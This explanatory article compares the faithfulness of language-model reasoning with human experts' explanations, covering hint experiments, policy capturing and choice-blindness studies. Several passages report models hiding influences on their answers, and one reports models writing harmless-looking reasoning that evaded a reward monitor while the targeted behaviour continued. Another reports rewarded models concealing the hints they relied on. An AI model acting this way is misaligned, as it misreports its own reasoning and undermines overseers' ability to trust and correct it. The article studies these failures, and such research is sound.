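# Faithfulness of AI-generated rationales compared with human experts' after-the-fact explanations

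## What a rationale is and what makes it faithful

A rationale is the set of reasons that a person or a language model gives for a decision, whether before, during or after making it. People in skilled occupations pass on much of their knowledge this way. For example, a trainee in a bank's lending office watches an experienced loan officer refuse an application and asks why. The officer mentions two missed payments, and the trainee remembers this for the next file. The trainee can now also give the file to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, and it will answer the same question.

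Either answer can mislead the trainee. The officer may have refused the loan for some other reason without knowing it. The model's text may describe a sensible way of assessing loans that played no part in its decision. Psychologists have compared people's stated reasons with their decisions for more than fifty years, and computer scientists took up the same problem for language models in the 2020s.

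### Truth about the case and truth about the decider

A loan officer who says "I refused because of the two missed payments" claims both that the applicant missed two payments and that those payments led the officer to refuse. The credit file settles the first claim but has no bearing on the second.

Four terms describe different qualities of a rationale. A rationale is correct if what it says about the case is true. It is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the decision, and complete if it includes everything that made a real difference to the decision. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

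Suppose an applicant earns $60,000 a year, missed two payments last year and moved to the present address five months ago. The officer has these three cues (a cue is one piece of information about a case that can influence a decision) and refuses the loan. The same refusal can come with very different rationales:

| What produced the refusal | Reason the officer gives | Correct | Faithful | Complete | Plausible |
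|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stay at the address | "Two missed payments" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Short stay at the address | "Only five months at this address" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not to a manager who thinks this a poor reason |
| Short stay at the address | "Missed payments and a short stay" | Yes | No, it adds a cause that had no effect | Yes | Yes |
| Missed payments and short stay | "Two missed payments" | Yes | As far as it goes | No | Yes |
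| Officer misread the income as $6,000 | "The income is far too low" | No | Yes | Yes | To anyone without the file |

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness differently, making completeness part of it. Under this definition, a faithful explanation must identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how the factors combine. It can simplify, as long as it gets the important causes right, and need not record every internal computation. Good reasoning isn't strictly required either, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately, like the officer who misread the income. Keeping completeness separate from faithfulness is useful when discussing teaching, because an officer who mentions the missed payments but leaves out the address has still told the trainee something true about the decision.

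*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) largely popularized the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations in AI research. Jacovi and Goldberg warned researchers against asking people to rate how faithful an explanation is. People who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

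Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader of a medical explanation whose flaw a doctor would notice. Trainees risk the same mistake because they ask for reasons when they cannot yet judge them. But they still need plausible explanations. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, observe that someone learning to solve a problem needs an explanation that makes sense to people, while a doctor who relies on a model's diagnosis needs a faithful one.

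Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will find inputs where the explanation doesn't match the process. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use and kind of case.

### Why reasoning that comes first can still be post hoc

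Many language models write out their working before they answer, in text called the chain-of-thought. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm might write that the third side is 13 cm, then add the three sides to get 30 cm. A model generates each piece of text based on the text before it. The written steps can therefore help produce the answer, and readers easily assume that they did.

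A rationale can appear before a decision on the page without having led to it. For example, a person can list pros and cons after already deciding. A post hoc rationalization is a rationale made up to support a decision already reached by other means. "Post hoc" here means after the decision was made, and a decision may be made well before anyone announces it.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early decisions in five small models. They gave the models yes-or-no questions and recorded their internal activity just before the reasoning began. A simple statistical classifier, or probe, could usually predict the eventual answer from this activity alone. It scored above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its scores were lowest, between 0.69 and 0.88, on logical deduction, which was also the task where written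 reasoning generally improved the models' accuracy most. The researchers then pushed the internal activity toward the opposite answer while the model wrote. The answer often flipped, and the reasoning changed to support the new answer. In one case, a model justified its new answer by stating that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report similar results for models deciding whether to use an outside tool. In some cases they could detect the decision before the model had written any reasoning.

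Within a single chain-of-thought, some of the text can help produce the answer and the rest can rationalize it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each sentence and forced an answer. The answer typically settled in one abrupt step, after 13 to 23% of the text in one model and 43 to 68% in another. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers before that step, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, against 95% when they altered the later part. They used only problems on which reasoning helped, so their figures may not hold for questions that a model can answer at once. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) included easy questions, on which two large models often had their answer almost from the start but went on writing as if undecided. On hard science questions, the written reasoning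 tracked the models' internal state much more closely.

A chain-of-thought can be unfaithful to how the model solved a problem even when it describes a correct way to solve it. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the model's internal activity found that it made a rough estimate, "something near 36" plus "something near 60", alongside a more exact calculation. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

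### Confabulation, lying and omission

The officer in the earlier example refused because of the short stay at the address but gives the reason as "two missed payments." If the bank forbids its staff to count the address, and the officer knows that the address decided the matter, the answer is a lie. If the officer believes that the missed payments decided it, the answer is a confabulation, which is a false account of one's own reasons given with no intent to deceive. If both cues mattered, the answer is an omission, because it is true but leaves out the short stay.

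The words are the same in all three cases, so a reader cannot tell the cases apart from a transcript, but they need different remedies. A promise of confidentiality may lead a liar to tell the truth, but it has no effect on an officer who has already answered honestly.

These terms need care when applied to models. Sincerity is hard to establish in a model, and most experiments can show only that a cause is missing from the rationale or that a stated cause had no effect. Cox and colleagues use "confabulation" for false premises about the case, such as the one about Messi, whereas the term as used for people refers to errors about the person making the decision.

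*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides a real counterpart to the invented loan. It had seven models act as loan officers and compared their decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 applications, and where the decision flipped it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in one response and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Using the same ratio to justify opposite decisions is worse than leaving out religion, because the ratio cannot explain the difference. One flipped pair might be chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run, but chance does not explain a consistent tilt over 2,500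 applications.

### Policy capturing

Comparing pairs shows that a cue matters. Policy capturing also estimates how much, by regressing many decisions on the cues. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out the method for clinicians. It treats each decision as a weighted sum:

decision = (weight 1 × cue 1) + (weight 2 × cue 2) + … + error

Regression finds the weights that make the errors as small as possible overall; in practice it also adds a constant, the starting level of the ratings. Suppose the loan officer rates eight applicants from 0 to 100, and the eight files cover every combination of the three cues:

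| Income | Repayment record | Time at address | Officer's rating | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clean | Long | 92 | 90 |
| High | Clean | Short | 64 | 66 |
| High | Missed payments | Long | 48 | 50 |
| High | Missed payments | Short | 28 | 26 |
| Low | Clean | Long | 72 | 74 |
| Low | Clean | Short | 52 | 50 |
| Low | Missed payments | Long | 36 | 34 |
| Low | Missed payments | Short | 8 | 10 |

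Count the favorable value of each cue as 1 and the unfavorable value as 0. Applicants with a clean record average 70 and those with missed payments average 30, so the record has a weight of 40. The same subtraction gives 16 for income and 24 for time at the address:

rating = 10 + (16 × income) + (40 × record) + (24 × address) + error

As shares of the total, the weights found in the officer's decisions are 20% for income, 50% for the record and 30% for the address. These weights are the officer's tacit policy. Suppose we then ask the officer to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, and the officer gives 45 to income, 50 to the record and 5 to the address. That is the stated policy. It matches the tacit policy on the record, but gives income more than twice its actual weight and the address only a sixth. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) made this comparison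 for British family doctors' prescribing. A model could be tested the same way, by rating the same eight files and dividing the same 100 points.

Small gaps between the two policies mean little, because there is more than one way to convert weights into shares. Hoffman multiplied each cue's standardized weight by its correlation with the judgments, then divided by the share of variation that the whole formula explained. This method gives the officer weights of about 11, 66 and 24%. The address still has several times the influence the officer reports, but the stated and calculated weights for the record no longer match.

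Correlated cues cause more trouble. The eight files avoid this by crossing every cue with every other, but in a real bank, people with long-standing addresses may also tend to have clean records. Hoffman gives an example in which a cue that has no correlation with the judgments receives a weight of −0.57, only because it is correlated with another cue that matters. Under his relative weights, that cue's weight is zero.

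The formula also fits real experts less closely than it fits an invented expert. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of Irish family doctors and patients with back pain, such formulas accounted on average for 78% of the variation in judgments of severity and 71% in judgments of future disability. The rest may come from inconsistency or from rules that a weighted sum cannot express, such as ignoring income whenever there are missed payments.

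Even a model that fits an officer's decisions very well does not show how the officer reached them. Hoffman called such a model "paramorphic," which Harries glosses as having the same shape. The formula reproduces the pattern of the decisions, but the thinking behind them may take another form. Because the weights describe a series of decisions, they can show that an officer's general account of the job is wrong, but they cannot prove which factor decided a particular case.

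### Tacit knowledge and acquiring a practice

An officer who misstates the weights can still be good at lending. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words, such as how they recognize a face. A tacit policy, by contrast, is a set of numbers that an analyst finds in someone's decisions, and that person may be able to state all of them.

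The trainee wants to learn the officer's practice, so as to handle new cases unaided about as well as the officer does. Repeating the officer's reasons is not enough for this. Suppose the trainee adopts the stated policy and divides the formula's 80 points accordingly, with 36 for income, 40 for the record and 4 for the address. The trainee then gives 86 to an applicant with a high income, a clean record and a short stay, and 54 to one with a low income, a clean record and a long stay. The officer gave them 64 and 72, so the trainee now prefers the applicant whom the officer ranks lower.

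That could make the trainee a worse or a better lender, depending on which borrowers repay. If time at an address does not predict repayment, the trainee could learn a better practice from the officer's unfaithful explanation than the one the officer actually follows.

Barez and colleagues argue that people should not accept a model's stated reasons without separate evidence of what produced the answer. A common reply is that human experts explain themselves no better, yet people still learn from them. Others argue that explanations from both models and experts, despite their errors, contain information about how they make decisions. Some would set faithfulness aside for teaching, arguing that a rationale can misdescribe how the decision was made and still show a learner how to handle the case.

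## The view that a model's stated reasons are not its reasons

Barez and colleagues argue that models often, though not always, omit or misdescribe what produced an answer, and that the inaccurate rationales read just like the accurate ones. They therefore ask for separate evidence of what produced the answer.

Many researchers take the text as an explanation anyway. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can do serious harm: 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a sign, while its written reasoning is that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust the text will look for a failure to detect the cyclist and leave the faulty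 classification unfixed.

Occasionally a reader can see from the text alone that the written steps did not produce the answer. Barez and colleagues describe how a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm can calculate the third side as 16 cm, then add 13 cm to the other two sides without comment and get the correct total of 30 cm. The written steps would give 33 cm. Most unfaithful rationales contain no such inconsistency, so researchers add something that influences the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

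### The hint experiment

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Suppose it picks C.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to another option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches from C to B. If it stays with C or moves to D, drop the case.
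4. Read the reasoning from the second run and check whether it mentions the hint.

The score is the percentage of kept cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint. Since only the hint changed between the two runs, a switch to the hinted option is good evidence that the hint caused it, just as two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion can show that religion affects the decision. A few switches will happen by chance, because a model that changes its answer at random would land on the hinted option about one time in three.

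Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran an early test of this view on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one setup, the prompt opened with solved examples whose correct option was always (A). This pattern influenced the models' answers to the next question, but their explanations did not mention it. When a bias added to the prompt favored a wrong answer, the models often argued for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. On another task, the models gave answers that matched social stereotypes and justified them on other grounds.

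In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran the test on two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Some of the hints simulated wrongdoing, for example by telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers can't explain the omissions. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

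Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was contrived. The questions were multiple-choice and easy enough that the models did not need to write out their reasoning. A harder task might force a model to show the reasoning it actually uses.

Later models have scored higher. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. Each model switched to the hinted answer in between 20 and 45% of its hinted runs. The share of those switches in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. Two models, each with 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

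The same model could also score very differently on different types of hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the hints about what an automatic grader expected, but only 24.2% of the hints about a professor's opinion. A model that usually acknowledges one kind of influence may therefore not acknowledge another.

### What counts as mentioning a hint

DeepSeek R1 has scored 39%, 59%, 75% and 95% on versions of this test. Anthropic reported the 39%. The 59% comes from an experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, in which DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same reasoning training, scored only 7%. Young obtained both the 75% and the 95% from the same set of R1 responses by using different judges.

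Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 switched answers. The simplest was a search for 38 phrase patterns, such as references to a professor's suggestion. It counted 74.4% of the cases as acknowledging the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to review the cases that the search had missed raised the total to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Young asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint and did not merely mention it, counted 69.7%. The gap varied greatly with the kind of hint:

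| Hint | What the model reads | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Earlier answer | The model chose B in a previous conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | A tag labeled as the answer key contains B | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen key | Someone with unauthorized access to the answer key found that the answer is B | 88.4% | 79.4% |

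For the professor hint, the panel method counted 883 cases as acknowledged that Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened in 2 cases. Nearly all of the disagreement is over reasoning that mentions the professor but that Sonnet classified as not relying on the professor's opinion. Whether such reasoning is an honest account depends on what the reader needs. A reader can tell from the mention that the professor's opinion might have mattered, but not that the model would have answered differently without it.

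The choice of judge also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet. Young compared the judges only with one another, not with human readers' labels, so there is no independent way to pick the right one. The rise from 25% in 2025 to as much as 90% in 2026 therefore can't be read as progress in the models. Young's hints were also more explicit than Anthropic's, which may have made them easier to mention. Even under the most lenient method, 17% of the switched answers had no acknowledgment of the hint.

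### Whether an omission makes the rest false

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to the hint experiment on the grounds that an incomplete rationale can still be faithful in what it includes. A model's computation is spread across many parts at once, so any readable account must leave things out, and omitting the hint shows only that the account is incomplete.

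Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint experiment on three small models and found that at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it did not mention the hint. They got similar results with larger models, and also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer partly through the reasoning that follows it.

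This corrects the idea that such reasoning plays no part in the answer, but reasoning can contribute to an answer and still mislead a learner. Suppose a manager tells a loan officer that an applicant seems unreliable. The officer then reads the file looking for faults, finds two missed payments and refuses the loan because of them. The officer would have approved the same file if the manager had said nothing, so a trainee who concludes that two missed payments mean a refusal has learned a rule that the officer does not follow.

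Zaman and Srivastava also argue that if a model leaves out a hint only because it is being brief, then sampling more responses should eventually produce one that mentions it. They call their measure faithful@k. If *n* sampled responses switch to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

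where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor hint, one model reached about 0.9 at 16 responses, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answer options, extra responses made little difference.

The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 20 responses switch and only 2 of them mention the hint. The chance of seeing a mention is 10% if we read one of these responses and 76% if we read ten, although the model is the same. People who ask a model for its reasons usually read one response. The result does show that the model can produce the missing reason, which would be useful to someone willing to ask many times. But the results for metadata and marks are flat, so there are some influences that these models hardly ever mention, however often one asks.

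### Contradictions without a planted hint

A trainee's questions don't contain planted hints, so the hint experiment doesn't show how often rationales are unfaithful in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to plainly worded questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of two items, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" The correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair.

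One pair compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. The explanation in the printed response was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time the explanation was that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, but the second rejects the kind of comparison the first relies on.

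A single contradiction could be an accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and set three conditions. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question of the pair than on the other. It had to lean toward yes or toward no across all questions of that type, and that lean had to be toward the wrong answer on the question it did worse on. GPT-4o-mini met all three conditions on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, on 0.04% (two pairs).

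These percentages are not comparable with the hint results, because the hint experiment counts only cases in which a known influence changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs, including the many on which a model had no lean to conceal. This is how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could leave out most hints and still contradict itself on only two pairs. Consistency also does not prove faithfulness. An officer who always refuses applicants for their short stays but always cites their income is consistent without giving the real reason.

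Arcuschin and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that changing the order of a question may change which facts a model recalls. If a model recalls one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second, its reasoning may accurately record a mistake. But they found that the models altered facts in a systematic direction, and that the models' internal activity partly encoded this bias before any reasoning began. Faulty recall also fits the river example poorly, because the model placed both locations correctly each time and changed only its standard for "south".

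More reasoning did not always reduce the contradictions. They became slightly more common when the researchers raised the limit on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Under the higher limit, the model made up reasons to answer yes or no to some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

### Thinking text and final answers

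Reasoning models write a long thinking text and then a final answer, which often includes its own explanation. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with hint words in 93% of its thinking texts and none of its 819 final answers.

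Young's word lists were crude. They included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint and are more likely to appear in a thinking text thousands of words long. This probably inflates the gap, though it can hardly explain a result like GPT-OSS-120B's. Someone who reads only the final answer will miss much of what the model wrote about its influences.

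The thinking text has its own weakness, because models often keep writing after their answer has settled. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences after this point often began with words of doubt or rechecking, as if the answer were still open. Ending the reasoning at about this point cut up to 55% of the text with little loss of accuracy. Earlier in the text, the models were often confident in one answer before switching to another, so a change of mind there is probably real.

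Text that a model writes after settling on an answer is post hoc, but it can still be faithful. Lanham and colleagues (2023) gave this warning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they cut reasoning short to see whether the answer would change. A loan officer who refuses an application at a glance because of missed payments, and writes up that reason in the afternoon, has given a faithful post hoc account. Early commitment shows only that the later text did not produce the answer, not whether the text describes what did.

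### Explanations given afterward

The closest parallel to an expert's after-the-fact explanation is a model's reply when someone asks how it reached an answer it has already given. In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and then described carrying the 1, although it had reached the total another way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one internal calculation estimated the total while another worked out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the low to mid nineties and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95.

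This is strong evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, since the researchers could compare it with the computation itself instead of inferring the cause from behavior. However, Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, and some of what it captures may be a product of the tools. The example also concerns an explanation given afterward, so it doesn't show that models misreport steps they write down as they go.

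The same researchers found both faithful and unfaithful steps in Claude's written reasoning. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, they could see it compute the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as its text described. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily calculate, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that would lead to that answer.

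In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) studied how six models explain their mistakes after learning of them. Lee gave the models three students' answers to "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked which writer was 17, which was 28 and which was 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, but reported an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time. Lee then revealed the true ages and asked each model what had led it to its choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model.

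Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of the process. That goes further than the experiment supports, since it used only three short texts and counted words. DeepSeek V4 may well have relied on stereotypes, in which case its explanation was faithful. The results do show that the model with the most self-critical explanations had the worst judgment, so a learner should not take a frank and articulate diagnosis as a sign of expertise. The models also knew the right answers when they explained themselves, so they could have worked out a likely reason for the error from the ages and the texts, as any outsider could.

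Wording alone can change what a model reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four frontier models of late 2025 an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at each step. The models could use a tool described as clearing built-up strain and returning them to a neutral state, though it did nothing to the task. After using it, they lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, whereas a tool with a neutral description had less effect. Szeider points out that the ratings might have tracked a real internal change caused by the wording. The ratings were also reports of a state, not reasons for a decision. Still, they changed with the tool's description even though the models made no progress on the task.

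### Why stated reasons diverge from causes

One proposed cause is that developers seldom reward accurate self-description. They can check whether an answer is right much more easily than whether a model has correctly described how it got there. Anthropic tested whether rewarding right answers might also improve the descriptions. It trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its reasoning would also mention more of its influences. The rate at which Claude mentioned hints at first rose by 63% relative to the starting level on a test of general knowledge and by 41% on one of graduate-level science. The rates then leveled off at 28% and 20% despite further training.

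In another Anthropic experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned using the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. In one question about what increases the risk of cancer, the hint pointed to fish, and the model argued at length for fish without mentioning the hint. A learner who trusted that explanation would come away with false medical reasoning and a false account of how the model chose its answer.

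Models also learn how to explain from people's explanations. Anthropic suggests this happened with the addition problem. The model learned to describe carrying the 1 from textbooks and worked solutions, but it had to learn to do the sums internally, with no description to copy, and it developed a different method. If this is right, a model's account will tend to match a field's standard method even when the model uses another. Nobody has tested the idea directly, but it would explain why such accounts sound so much like a teacher's.

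A third cause is reward for reasoning that looks good. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which developers had a monitor read a model's reasoning and made its verdict part of the reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the behavior the monitor was meant to catch. Young suggests, but did not test, that a milder version of this may explain the gap between thinking text and final answers. If training rewards only the final answer, a model may learn to keep the hint in its thinking text, where it helps, and leave it out of the answer, where it would look suspicious.

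The last cause is how the models compute, and better training might not remove it. A language model processes information along many paths at once, while its text gives one step after another. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the square root of 144. It might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, run through a method for finding roots and match the problem to similar ones from its training, all at once. A rationale that gives only the multiplication describes just one of these paths. Deleting that step from the text may not change the answer, because another path can produce the same answer. Barez and colleagues caution that most of the evidence for this comes from small models.

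New designs could widen the gap. The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). A model with recurrent depth passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more computation without writing anything down. Astra reportedly makes only limited use of the technique. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, worried that developers might extend it until models reason almost entirely outside the text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving the ability to monitor chain-of-thought is a core goal of the company's research. If more of the computation moves out of the text, a chain-of-thought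 could be accurate and still describe only a small part of what produced the answer.

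## The view that human experts explain themselves no better

Like models, people leave out what influenced them, cite things that made no difference and describe a standard method when they used another. On the parity view, an experienced doctor's or loan officer's account of a decision is no more faithful than a model's, so a learner who accepts the expert's account has no good reason to reject the model's. The most famous evidence for this view comes from lay people making choices they had no training in. Evidence from experts is scarcer, and critics disagree about how to interpret it.

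### Shoppers, students and swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, ran what looked like a consumer survey, asking 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected them. In a similar survey, 378 people chose among four different nightgowns and also tended to prefer the one on the right.

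In the stocking study, as in the hint experiment on models, something irrelevant shifted the answers, and participants left it out of their stated reasons. Nisbett and Wilson found the same with 81 students who memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon". Students who had memorized that pair were more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known brand or their mothers using it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably had an effect, but these reports matched the pairs' effects poorly. For some words, nobody reported an influence, and for others, the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number probably influenced.

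People also named causes that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. When students who had read the shorter version were shown the missing lines, they predicted almost exactly the same effect.

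Because of that match, Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause it, as an outside observer would, rather than by looking back at what happened in their minds. Their reports would therefore be accurate when the real cause is also the obvious one.

An older experiment they cite, by the psychologist Norman Maier, fits this account. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. When they were stuck, he set one cord swinging as if by accident, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Just under a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea came from picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless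 hint and denied that the real one had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits in their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The factor the researchers varied may also have been one of several causes, in which case a subject who named another could have been right. None of the subjects were experts in what they were deciding.

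Nearly thirty years later, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that people constantly cited this article but that no experimental program had continued its work. They offered their own method, choice blindness, to fill the gap. In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On six trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of those six, the experimenter had used sleight of hand to swap in the photograph they had rejected.

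People noticed the swap at once in about 13% of cases. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes cases where they said later that something had seemed wrong. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The reasons people gave for swapped choices were as detailed, confident and emotional as those for real ones. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that follow-up interviews confirmed participants had not simply been afraid to speak up.

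This is the clearest evidence that people confabulate fluently and that listeners cannot recognize confabulations by how they sound. It is weaker evidence of how often people confabulate when nobody has tricked them. Some of the reasons people gave for their real choices may have been faithful, but the experiment could not check them.

### Objections to the stocking study

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their claim in a form that no evidence could refute. They also offered another reading of the stocking study, which Newell and Shanks (2014) develop in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Shoppers usually examined the stockings from left to right, and they may have followed the rule "if this pair is at least as good as the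 last one, prefer this pair". Because the stockings were identical, that rule would always lead to the pair on the far right. If so, position affected the choice only by setting the order of comparison, and shoppers who cited quality and denied the influence of position were telling the truth. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who sees apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

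On this reading, the shoppers resemble the loan officer who misread the income, because they described their decision correctly despite being wrong about the case. However, the rule is only a possibility. No shopper mentioned it, and Nisbett and Wilson did not ask about it, so the study cannot show whether the shoppers' reasons were faithful.

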